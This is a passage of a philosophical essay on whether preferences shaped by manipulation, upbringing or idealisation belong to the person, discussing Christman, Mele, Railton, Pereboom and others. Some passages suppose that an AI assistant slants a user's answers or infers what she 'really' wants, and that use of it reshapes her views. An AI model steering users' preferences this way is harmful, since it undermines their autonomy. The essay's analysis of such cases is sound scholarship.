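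Brown would like platforms to ask users what they want to see, offer them a choice of feeds, or let them discuss their recommendations with a language model. But many users ignore the controls they already have, and a feed that served only the desires they already endorsed could keep them from discovering others. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. She probably would not have asked for these herself.

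Users can also draw the wrong conclusion from what they see. Brown imagines Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she must behave like a conservative, and begins to limit contact with her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because of where she lives. Like the people in the choice-blindness experiments, Farah endorses something because of a false belief about her own past behaviour. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices, including whether "users like you" means people who behave similarly or people who live nearby.

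The AI developer Anthropic adopted reflective endorsement as a standard in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company writes that whether users may rely on Claude for a task depends in large part on whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who needs a working program may be happy never to learn how to write one. The standard is written guidance rather than a formal constraint on what the model optimises, and Claude has to predict what a user would approve of. It also has the problem of planted approval, since long reliance on an assistant might change what a person thinks about relying on it.

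On an endorsement account, if each of the four residents would stand behind not wanting the bus line, all four preferences are their own, including Ana's. Dan's is his own even if his conversations with the assistant produced both the preference and his approval of it, unless the account adds a condition like Dworkin's about how people come to approve of their preferences.

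## History: a preference is yours if it was formed in the right way

In *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, Killmister retells a story from Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann and Beth are philosophers at the same university. Ann gives nearly all her time to her work, while Beth values a rounded life and limits her hours. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires people to secretly alter Beth's brain. Afterwards, Beth has exactly Ann's values, drops her other interests, and works as long and as gladly as Ann does. Like Mele's other Beth, the kind woman who wakes up with a killer's values, she fully approves of what she now does.

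Many philosophers conclude that Ann's devotion to work is her own and Beth's is not. Since their present minds are alike, the difference must lie in their pasts. Historical accounts generalize this and hold that a preference is a person's own only if she formed it in an acceptable way. This requirement also explains why the dean cannot defend Beth's long hours by pointing out that she likes them, since he caused her to like them.

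Someone who thinks that only the present matters to autonomy can deny that Ann and Beth differ in it, as Frankfurt apparently would, or look for a hidden difference between their minds. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, discusses David Shoemaker's suggestion that people with implanted motives cannot reflect on them critically or change them. Weimer replies that a manipulator can leave the victim's ability to reflect intact and make the new values so central that she judges everything else by them. Beth might think hard about whether her friends are worth time away from her research without ever questioning whether the research deserves that time.

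### Christman's original conditions

Outside influences shape everyone, so outside influence alone cannot disqualify a preference. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, therefore looks for a way to tell which influences do disqualify one. He notes that hypnosis and subliminal messages make people want something, whereas a locked door stops them from doing what they already want, so a theory that covers only obstacles leaves out such influences.

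Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, factors that inhibit self-reflection did not influence her lack of resistance, or would not have influenced it in the hypothetical case. Third, her self-reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

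Suppose a doctor's daughter comes to want to practise medicine after years of hearing about her mother's patients. She may never have noticed the desire growing, but she meets the first condition if she would not have minded had she noticed. Killmister lists uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and the lack of a minimal education as examples of what inhibits self-reflection. Christman's standard of minimal rationality is undemanding too. A person's beliefs must not be manifestly inconsistent, and her desires must be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

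These conditions give the expected answer about Beth. The dean acted in secret, presumably because she would have resisted if she had known. But the conditions do not automatically rule out any method of changing a person. Christman replies that for any method said to destroy autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For example, a woman who hires a hypnotist to make her enjoy exercise has chosen that method herself to reach her own goal.

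People sometimes resist an influence and are later glad of the result, which is a problem for a historical test. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, Christman (1993) mentions that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his crotchety old teacher used. Similarly, if Amy fought her parents every afternoon when they forced her to practise tennis, her present love of the game does not count as her own under the original conditions. Christman also concedes that chance circumstances can affect what someone would have done if she had paid attention. For example, a teenager might resist an influence on a bad day that she would have welcomed on a good one.

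### From resistance to alienation

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later changed the question to how a person would regard the preference given its history, rather than how she regards the history itself. Someone may think her parents were too strict and still accept the character she got from them. But suppose a revolutionary is devoted to her cause only because she was kidnapped and tortured years ago, a memory she has suppressed. If discovering this would make her disown the cause, her autonomy is in doubt.

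The fullest version of this view is in Christman's 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, and *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes it. It concerns a person's basic organising values and commitments. She must be competent to form effective intentions on the basis of a value, and she must have the general capacity to reflect critically on it. It must also be true that if she reflected on the value at length and without distortion, under a variety of conditions and in light of how it arose, she would not be alienated from it. To be alienated is to feel and judge that the value has no place in any acceptable story of her life.

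Christman describes alienation as a strong reaction in which a person feels bad about a desire, feels constricted by it as if by an external force, and wants to reject it or resist its effects. Most people have some traits that they neither embrace nor reject, and he thinks it may be healthy to accept these tensions with some irony. His condition is therefore easier to meet than Frankfurt's wholeheartedness. Both his condition and Colburn's test for covert influence depend on what would happen if the person learned where her preference came from. But the injured runner clearly meets Christman's condition if he does not mind what he learns.

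According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Politics of Persons*, Christman also allows that a commitment can be autonomous even if the person could not give it up. The reviewer objects, however, that people could pass Christman's test without ever asking what a good life is, as long as they would not be alienated if they did ask. Other people may also end up deciding what someone would think if she reflected, although Christman wants people to speak for themselves. Khader's account has a similar problem, because an official who dislikes a preference can too easily assume that its holder would disown it if she knew its history.

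Quante complains that Christman leaves unclear how much alienation is too much. If only deep alienation counts, a person could be quite unhappy with one of her values and it would still be hers. If any alienation counts, the test becomes about as demanding as the requirement of wholeheartedness that Christman wanted to avoid. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous and ask whether they are only when something specific challenges that presumption.

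Even careful reflection can mislead, as Christman himself illustrates with Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*. Jude is in love with his cousin Sue, but he is married and has a strict Christian upbringing. When he examines his feelings, he decides they are only a friend's concern for a relative. By reflecting, he becomes estranged from the desire that is more truly his. Christman gives a political response, that institutions should still treat citizens as the ones who speak for their own values, even though citizens often know themselves poorly.

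### Who judges the history?

Benson's example of a student who wants "the right look" was an objection to Christman's original conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benson thinks the student has absorbed the norms of beauty so deeply that she would not have resisted them even if she had been aware of absorbing them. Under those conditions the desire would count as hers, although oppression seems to have produced it.

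Christman's revised test might do better, because the student would have to consider how she learned to measure her worth by her looks. Some women are angry when they think about this. Others may know all about the fashion industry and still agree with its standards. A student might also judge the standards silly but still feel comfortable only when she meets them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, either a negative judgment or a negative emotional reaction is enough for alienation, so her desire would not be her own. On the wording that Quante quotes, alienation requires both, so the desire might still be hers.

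Killmister defends Christman against Benson's kind of objection. Someone who has absorbed one set of norms can use her other values to examine them. The student also cares about her work and her friends, and if she reconciles the norms of beauty with the rest of what she believes, they have plausibly become hers. A different person might owe all her values to indoctrination. But anyone who says those values are not really hers seems to assume that she has a truer self, untouched by society, and most of Christman's critics do not believe in such a self.

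This answer handles the student's case well but Beth's poorly. We can see what is wrong in her case without imagining an untouched self, because she had an ordinary self, formed over decades among other people, and the dean replaced part of it. Yet if she learned today what he did, she might be delighted, because by her new standards he saved her from wasting her evenings. Weimer argues against the revised test in general that a person's reaction to her history depends on her present mind, which the manipulator has changed.

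Christman could say that Beth's reflection is distorted, because he excludes factors that guarantee a particular result and her implanted values may do that. But Ann's values may determine just as firmly what she would say about her past. To count only Beth's reflection as distorted, we already need to know that the dean's method was illegitimate, which is what Christman hoped to learn from her reaction. The revision therefore handles the piano teacher case better than the original conditions did, but it handles Beth's case worse.

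### Values that bypass judgment

In *Autonomous Agents*, Mele argues that a value is not authentically a person's own if it is compelled, in a special sense that he marks with an asterisk. Her own opinion does not settle the question. As Weimer explains it, a value is compelled if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and, as a result, she is practically unable to shed it. These capacities include the ability to assess and revise her values, and to identify with a value after informed reflection. She is practically unable to shed a value if her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions in which she could give it up, and those conditions will not arise by themselves.

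Mele adds two exceptions. A value is not compelled if the person arranged the bypassing herself, as when a woman hires a hypnotist to make her enjoy exercise. Nor is it compelled if the person has, or once had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with it, unless those attitudes were themselves compelled. Without that last condition, a manipulator could make a planted value count as uncompelled by planting approval of it too.

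Beth's devotion to work fails this test if she is now stuck with it, whatever she thinks of the dean. The cinema audience's desire for ice cream passes. The hidden frames bypass people's judgment, but anyone can get over wanting an ice cream, so the desire is not compelled. Colburn would still object to it. Mele designed his test for lasting changes to what a person values, and many desires produced by minor trickery pass it.

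### Upbringing and people without a past

Parents bypass their children's judgment all the time, because small children have little judgment to engage. Mele accepts this and adds that such values are compelled only if the child cannot later shed them. His example is a child whose parents describe hell so vividly that she can never bring herself to doubt that God exists. Killmister agrees about this child but thinks the test would also count values from good upbringings as compelled. She imagines Julie, whose parents taught her, before she could weigh evidence, that a woman's worth does not depend on her looks. Julie could not now stop believing this, and she leaves her partner when he says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts.

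It seems perverse to say that Julie's conviction is not her own. She has thought about it as an adult and found it reasonable, which seems to qualify her for Mele's exception for supporting attitudes. But she judged it using a respect for reasons and evidence that her parents also instilled in her early, and that she also can't shed. If that respect is compelled, it can't exempt any other attitude, and people would lose their autonomy by reasoning as their parents taught them to.

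Mele could answer that nobody can bypass a capacity that does not exist yet. But that would also clear the parents who terrified their daughter with hell. The natural distinction is that Julie's upbringing left her able to question what she learned, while the frightened child's did not. That distinction concerns what each can do now as much as what happened to her in childhood.

In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) relies on a narrower condition, about responsibility rather than autonomy. It applies to someone who was responsible for having long-held values that ruled out even wanting to do a certain thing. Manipulators suddenly reverse those values without her consent, so that she either cannot help doing the thing or could refrain only because of values they gave her. Mele says she is not responsible for doing it. The condition does not cover ordinary upbringing, since small children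 have no long-standing values to reverse. It also does not cover people whose manipulators started early or worked slowly, though Christman had pointed out that brainwashers could direct an entire life.

Michael McKenna thinks that history does not matter for children who are just becoming responsible, because the values they start with are a matter of luck whether or not anyone implanted them. Mele replies with the case of Mickey, a nice little boy who wakes up one morning with a rascal's values, implanted by manipulators, and is gleefully unkind to a playmate. It seems unfair to blame Mickey. He had not chosen his earlier values, but he had been learning from what happened when he acted on them, and without the manipulators he would hardly have been unkind.

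Mele also imagines Athena, an adult who never had a childhood. She comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and she can shed any of them at will. Christman's conditions are hard to apply to her because there was no process for her to resist. Mele thinks that if Athena is possible, she could own her values from the first moment. He therefore requires only that people not have the wrong kind of past.

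Athena may be impossible. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a creature who appeared suddenly would have no thoughts at first, because thoughts depend on the right causal history. To avoid this objection, Mele describes "minutelings". Scientists grow their bodies for years, keeping them unconscious, then give each one a copy of a real person's psychology and a minute to live. Mele is undecided about whether a minuteling would be responsible for a decision it made in that minute. Intuitions about such beings are probably too weak to settle much, but they cast some doubt on the idea that having the right history is what makes a preference yours. Perhaps history matters only when something in it stops a preference from being yours.

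### Is a coherent mind enough?

If a person without a past could own her values, something about her present mind must make them hers. Structuralists such as Frankfurt think this is true of everyone. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, tries to defend this view without accepting that every product of manipulation is the person's own. On his view, a person owns a desire or other mental state if and only if it is part of, or partly grounded by, a coherent set of psychological states. To test for coherence, he asks whether a narrator who knew everything in her mind could explain what she does with an intelligible story that draws on her memories, other attitudes and plans, as well as her motive at the time.

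In Matheson's example, Larry goes to a stage hypnotist to lose his fear of clowns. The hypnotist instead gives him a desire to rob a bank and a desire to act on it, and the next day Larry robs the bank. He satisfies Frankfurt's conditions. But someone explaining the robbery could say little more than that Larry wanted to do it and wanted to want to, since nothing else in his mind leads to robbery, so the desire is not his. Harry robs banks regularly, and the hypnotist only makes his usual reasons more vivid to him on a day when he would have stayed at home. Matheson thinks that Harry owns what he does, and that a motivational poster might have had the same effect.

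The woman who wakes up with a killer's values fails this test too. She remembers a lifetime of kindness, so no intelligible story links her memories with her new plans. Philosophy-loving Beth probably fails it for the same reason. If she remembers guarding her free time until last Tuesday, her mind differs slightly from Ann's, and a structuralist can tell the two women apart without mentioning the past.

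But a more careful dean could solve the problem by replacing Beth's memories as well. Matheson accepts the equivalent result about the killer. He sees no good reason to deny that she is responsible once she has false memories to match her values, and he adds that on a psychological theory of identity she is no longer the same person. He compares her to a cake that a god makes in an instant, which is a cake even though nobody baked it.

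Matheson's view may be right about responsibility, where we ask whether an act expresses the character of the person who is there now. It is harder to accept when someone wants to rely on a preference, because it implies that the more of Beth's mind the dean replaces, the more fully the resulting preferences belong to their holder. If she is a new person, the dean has also ended the old one, and the new person's contentment hardly excuses that. The new person's preferences may still be the best guide to what would be good for her, which is a reason not to ignore them.

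### Keeping a preference

On Christman's original view, a desire that someone developed autonomously stays autonomous for as long as she has it. Mele's counterexample is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. She later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and judges that she should get rid of the craving, but she can't. Weimer agrees with Mele that the craving is no longer under her control, even though she developed it autonomously. But he points out that on Mele's mature theory the craving is not compelled, because Alice's judgment was not bypassed when she acquired it.

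In reply to Mele's criticism, Christman suggested that purely internal defects of motivation have more to do with positive freedom, a person's power to put her desires to good effect, than with autonomy. This protects his conditions by narrowing what they have to explain. Mele reports that Christman was also willing to require that a person be minimally rational now, not just while the desire was developing. In later work Christman goes further and says that an autonomous person must be able to alter the traits from which she is alienated, and Alice is plainly alienated from her craving.

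Weimer thinks it is too demanding to require that people be able to give up any value that is theirs, because Martin Luther did not lack autonomy just because he, as he supposedly told his judges, could do no other. Mele had earlier proposed the weaker condition that a person who cannot shed a desire must at least not rationally judge that she should shed it. Luther meets this condition, but Alice does not. Weimer then describes another addict, who has enough willpower to stop whenever she decides to but never considers stopping, because the drug has left her unable to think about anything except the next dose. She meets Mele's condition even though she is as trapped in her addiction as Alice.

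Weimer argues that both addicts have lost the ability to respond to a change in their circumstances. Drawing on Richard Arneson's work, he requires that a person be disposed and able to reconsider a desire rationally when unexpected evidence calls for it, and able to act on her conclusion. If someone had shown Luther reliable evidence that the passages he relied on were a recent forgery, and he could not even take it in, we would begin to doubt that he controlled his convictions.

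Weimer offers this as an addition to a historical test, because Beth might be quite open to evidence about how best to do her research. It also helps distinguish between cases of upbringing. Julie could presumably listen to an argument that she was wrong about women's worth, even if none would persuade her, whereas the child who fears hell for doubting cannot risk listening. In practice, one can also look for openness to evidence today, without reconstructing years of a person's life.

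On Christman's revised test, Ben's and Carla's preferences are their own. Ana's and Dan's are too, unless learning how they came to dislike the bus line would make them want to disown that preference. Mele's test probably accepts all four preferences, because even if resignation bypassed Ana's judgment or the assistant's slanted answers bypassed Dan's, both could still change their minds.

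## Idealised preferences: what a person would want if informed and reflective

Christman's revised test depends on how a person would feel about a preference if she reflected on where it came from. Some philosophers and economists give imagined reflection a larger role and hold that what is good for a person depends on her idealised preferences. These are the preferences she would have with full information, clear reasoning and time to reflect. Baber relies on a version of this view when she says that a student who enrols in Spanish without having heard of Sanskrit may really prefer Sanskrit.

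### Three ways to idealise

Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which appear in his behaviour, from his true preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or a strong passing emotion. True preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the frame of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi uses this distinction to explain how a person can want something that is bad for him, even if his own preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for him.

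Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, later gave the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants drug B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Since he would want drug A if he knew the medical facts, A is his informed preference. Addiction is a harder case, because an addict may already know the facts. Harsanyi thinks only the addict's own careful judgment can settle what he prefers. If he seriously decides to quit, quitting is his informed preference, even if he usually gives in to the craving. Harsanyi also excludes preferences he calls spurious, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands, or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

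In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Sennett describes and criticises in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. The person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect the result, so he ruled out evaluative language, rewards, punishments, artificially induced relaxation and the influence of anyone's prestige. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational otherwise. Suppose a woman has hated dogs since one bit her in childhood. Her aversion is irrational if it would fade once she had often and vividly reminded herself, with dogs around, how rarely they bite.

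In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) instead imagines an adviser. Lonnie feels ill while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is the same man with complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and no faults of reasoning. Lonnie's good is whatever Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want in Lonnie's position, in this case clear liquids. Railton uses what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because the two may need different things. For example, someone who knows every street in a city does not need a map, but he would want his ignorant self to carry one.

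### Why idealise at all?

These accounts start from the person's own concerns, so they don't require a list of goods like Nussbaum's. Lonnie-Plus recommends clear liquids because of Lonnie's body, tastes and situation, and a different traveller might get different advice. If a hermit would keep fasting even if he fully understood what it does to him, then he prefers to fast, however odd that seems to others.

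Idealising also corrects ignorance, like that of the women in Andhra Pradesh who did not know they were malnourished, and it corrects deception in the same way. If someone wants a house only because the seller lied about the damp, learning the truth removes the preference, and nobody has to establish what the seller intended.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch doubted that people who think preferences make things good have any reason to appeal to informed and reflective preferences instead of actual ones. We check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track a time that does not depend on it. If the position of the hands determined the time, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, idealising preferences seems to make sense only if they are supposed to track a goodness that does not depend on them, in which case preferences are not what makes things good.

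Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of their options, not of some independent goodness. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is not the one she would get. Sobel compares idealising to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers may have her cleanse her palate between samples, but they need no view about which flavour ought to win. This is a good reason to include information about what the options are like, but a weaker reason to require calm or long reflection, since a person may know exactly what an option is like and still be upset.

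### Can one adviser judge every life?

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that nobody could be the adviser these accounts need. Norlin (1995), in a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, illustrates the problem with the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, choosing either of these lives changes what a person can appreciate. To appreciate one of them fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

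Rosati also asks why anyone should care what such an adviser wants. Suppose a woman hurts her friends by pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them, but if the woman has no empathy herself, she may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and is told to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

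Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes a similar point with the example of David, who is miserable abroad and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. With full information he might become a music lover, but if he has no feeling for music now, it is unclear why this gives him a reason to go. Railton can reply that the adviser must imagine being in David's position, and would not send him to something that would only bore him. This answers the simple version of the objection, but it is less convincing if full information has changed what the adviser cares about, because he may then want David to acquire a love of music that David does not want.

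To defend full-information accounts, Norlin suggests limiting full information to what the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept the result. Rosati objects that these accounts tie people to their current motives even when those motives conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu replies, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that a person's ideals are among her motives, so an adviser has to take them into account.

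Sobel still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, but he raised a related difficulty in 1994. Suppose the adviser learns what different lives are like by living them one after another. After many first kisses, she can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody. What she learns from each life therefore depends on which lives came before it. *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong summary of Sobel's 1994 paper, also covers an adviser with amnesia, who forgets each life before starting the next. But her judgments at different stages may conflict, and she then needs a way to weigh them.

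The order of information can matter in more ordinary cases too. Someone deciding whether to have a child might spend a week with exhausted new parents and then a week with contented grandparents, or the reverse. She would learn the same facts either way but might end up with different preferences. Ice cream testers deal with the effect of order by varying the order of the flavours. Similarly, one could imagine a person learning the facts in every possible order, and rely only on the preferences that come out the same each time.

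That solution leaves some questions unanswered, which may be acceptable. According to *Against Utilitarianism*, Stephen Campbell proposes that the adviser compare lives in pairs and settle for a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa denies that she has to adopt the viewpoint of a life to judge it. This is enough for many purposes, since Ron's adviser can recommend drug A without comparing every life Ron might lead. But if whether someone wanted a child would depend on the order in which she received the information, there may be no such thing as what she would want if fully informed.

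### Who chooses the ideal conditions?

Franklin and colleagues point out that the requirements of full information, rational reflection, freedom from pressure and enough time are themselves meta-preferences, even if they look neutral, and that they determine which idealised preferences result. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and Franklin and colleagues cite research in which emotional decisions were sometimes more consistent than unemotional ones. A man who thinks he sees most clearly when he is in love would not want a calm adviser to choose his wife. Franklin and colleagues conclude that even the definition of acting in someone's best interests depends on that person's meta-preferences.

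Letting people choose the conditions under which their preferences are idealised makes idealising less of an imposition, but it raises Watson's question to Frankfurt again about why second-order preferences should have special authority. A wife whose upbringing taught her to trust her husband's judgment over her own might choose conditions under which his opinion always prevails. One could insist that she first idealise her views about how to reflect, but then someone has to choose the conditions for that idealisation too.

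The choice of idealising conditions can affect what a person is judged to want. Harsanyi requires a suitable frame of mind, but Brandt forbids inducing relaxation to produce one. Brandt also bans evaluative language, which matters even more for a woman who eats little because she thinks she deserves less than her husband. Facts about nutrition might not change that belief, and a friend who told her she was worth as much as her husband would break Brandt's rules.

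Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that conditions such as full information and the absence of psychosis do not exclude women's slavish desires. She adds a condition inspired by Immanuel Kant, under which such desires are irrational for someone who appreciates her own equal worth. This deals with the wife's case by including a value among the ideal conditions. Anyone who liked idealising because it started from the person's own concerns now has to defend that value. Harsanyi also adds a value when he excludes sadism and malice even when they are among a person's true preferences, an example of what the political philosopher Robert Goodin calls laundering preferences.

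### Manipulation that survives the facts

Brandt noticed that some desires would resist any amount of information because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and his definition counts these as rational. Sennett objects that the definition would also count as rational the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and his family. Sennett suggests a third category, the non-rational, for desires that facts would not affect. Desires that facts would create or strengthen are rational, and those that facts would alter are irrational. This is an improvement, because a desire should not gain authority from being unaffected by evidence.

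The problem is worse when someone has planted the desire. Beth, the philosopher whose dean secretly altered her brain, might be delighted to learn what he did, and her fully informed self would then advise her to keep working long hours. Idealising removes false beliefs that a manipulator has planted, but it starts from the person's current values, including any that were planted.

One could idealise Beth as she was before the dean interfered. That gives the answer most people would expect, but only because we have already chosen the earlier Beth as the right starting point, and that choice depends on her history. This method also offers little to a person whose parents shaped her from infancy, since she has no earlier values to return to.

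Railton's account may do somewhat better than Brandt's, because his adviser knows how each option would affect the person's health and satisfaction. Railton accepts that a culture can teach people to want what is against their interests. Beth's adviser will know if her new life is making her ill, and will probably care, but has no obvious reason to object if it makes her content.

### Is there a rational self underneath?

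Economists face a practical version of these problems, because real choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant. Behavioural economists commonly treat such choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification and criticise it for implicitly picturing a human being as a rational agent with true preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors. Economists who use this picture assume that the inner agent is rational without explaining how it thinks.

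Suppose a diner takes fruit when the fruit is at the front of the counter and cake when the cake is. He knows how both taste and how both will affect his weight. Correcting his reasoning does not show which choice, if either, is a mistake, because he has made no error about either dessert. Perhaps his only preference between them is the one produced by their placement.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural version, purified preferences can be the result of making a person's attitudes coherent, so they need not depend on the implausible idea of a hidden reasoner inside the person. But a diner who sometimes chooses fruit and sometimes cake could become coherent by always choosing either one. Unless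 his other attitudes favour one of them, someone else has to choose for him.

Harsanyi invites the criticism when he writes of a person's preferences "at some deeper level". The criticism applies less to Railton, because Lonnie-Plus is an imaginary person and not a part of Lonnie. But Railton still assumes there is a fact about what Lonnie-Plus would advise, which is easy to believe about milk and dehydration but harder about the diner.

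### When a machine does the idealising

*Against Utilitarianism* notes that full-information accounts resemble coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. On a smaller scale, an assistant might tell a user who says she wants to keep her job that she would want to leave it if she reflected.

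A person would have trouble checking what she would want if she were informed. Harsanyi admits that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. Experience can sometimes test them. In Railton's story, Lonnie is ill abroad, gives in to a craving for milk and feels worse. He then happens to buy 7-Up because the brand is familiar, and feels better the next morning. Over several trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, without ever learning why they help. Railton thinks people often discover their interests in this way, but that the process is less reliable when the effects are indirect. A user who leaves her job can't compare her new life with the one she would have had. Her new life may also change the values by which she judges the move.

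The system's designers have to decide what counts as better conditions for reflection. They choose which facts are relevant, in what order the imagined person learns them, whether she is calm, and when she has reflected enough. They must also make assumptions about which of her choices were mistakes, because behaviour alone cannot show this. Two companies could start from the same data about the same user and sincerely reach opposite conclusions about what she really wants. Letting her choose the conditions would help, but long use of an assistant might already have shaped her idea of good reflection.

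A more modest system could tell her which facts changed the imagined person's mind and let her draw the conclusion. If the reason for leaving her job is that her employer is nearly bankrupt, she can check the accounts herself. The system could still steer her by selecting the facts, and nobody has time to absorb everything an ideal adviser would know. But she would actually hold the resulting preference, so it can count as a vote, while a preference that a machine only predicts is at most evidence of what would be good for her.

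Carla's preference about the bus line is the most likely to survive idealisation because she formed it by reading the budget. Dan's survives only if he would still oppose the line after hearing the facts without his assistant's slant. Ana's and Ben's survive if they would keep the same tastes after fully and vividly imagining riding a restored bus, even though Ana acquired hers by giving up hope.

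## What separates manipulation from upbringing and persuasion?

A historical account has to say which ways of forming a preference are acceptable, and anyone who idealises preferences has to say which ways of informing people leave their judgment intact. Gerald Dworkin faced the same problem, because his theory requires that nobody has subverted a person's ability to reflect on what she wants. As Vice reports in *Personal Autonomy* (1999), he thought that spelling this out meant distinguishing, "in a non ad hoc fashion", influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that "promote and improve them". Most people would put hypnosis on a list of bad influences and leave school lessons off, but without a principle behind the list, we could not explain the difference or judge a technique that was unknown when the list was written.

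Since outside influences shape everyone's preferences, Vice reads Dworkin as ruling out certain influences rather than requiring preferences to have a particular origin. She thinks an influence permanently rules out autonomy only if it destroys a person's ability to assess and change their values. On this view, people can become autonomous after a bad upbringing. But the view doesn't explain what the dean did wrong when he secretly altered Beth's brain, because Beth can still assess her values, though only by the standards he gave her.

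### Professor Plum

The philosopher Derk Pereboom has argued that no line separates manipulation from upbringing or persuasion, at least where blame is concerned. He argues against compatibilism, the view that people can act freely and deserve blame even if the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future (determinism). His argument uses four stories about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets them out as follows.

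1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts thinking about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. They know that he will then decide to kill White and will want to decide this. Without the button, he would not have killed her.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not control him directly.
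3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously, and this made him reason selfishly much of the time.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and he kills White for selfish reasons.

In every story, Plum meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts from his own character, he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, he responds to reasons, and he can understand moral considerations and use them to guide his behavior.

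Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between the button and the programming could explain why Plum would be responsible in one case and not in the other. He says the same about the programming and the strict upbringing, and about the strict upbringing and ordinary life. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in ordinary life either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why he isn't responsible is that factors beyond his control determined his decision in every case. He denies that it matters whether those factors included other people, since Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that formed by chance had done what the neuroscientists did.

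The argument bears on Dworkin's demand because one of the steps between the button and ordinary life is an upbringing. Anyone who thinks a man's preferences can still be his own after a strict upbringing, but not after the button, has to explain how the two cases differ.

### Is there a relevant difference?

Compatibilists can answer that a relevant difference exists, or they can accept that Plum may be responsible even when the neuroscientists press the button. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, calls the first a soft-line reply and the second a hard-line reply. The hard-line reply is difficult to accept because most people feel that Plum is not responsible in the button case.

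Buckareff takes the soft line and argues that with the button, Plum does not even decide intentionally. He compares the case to one from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and chooses to produce exactly the movements the man intends. Whether the movements happen is up to the neurophysiologist. Buckareff thinks that Plum's decision likewise depends on someone else who intends the result and can guarantee it. This seems too strong, because the neurophysiologist takes over moving the man's body, whereas the neuroscientists change how Plum weighs his reasons and then leave the weighing to him.

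John Martin Fischer also distinguishes programming someone from intervening directly with a button. As Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks that someone can be responsible even if another agent designed him from the beginning of his life. He thinks direct intervention is different because the way of reasoning that then produces Plum's decision is not Plum's own.

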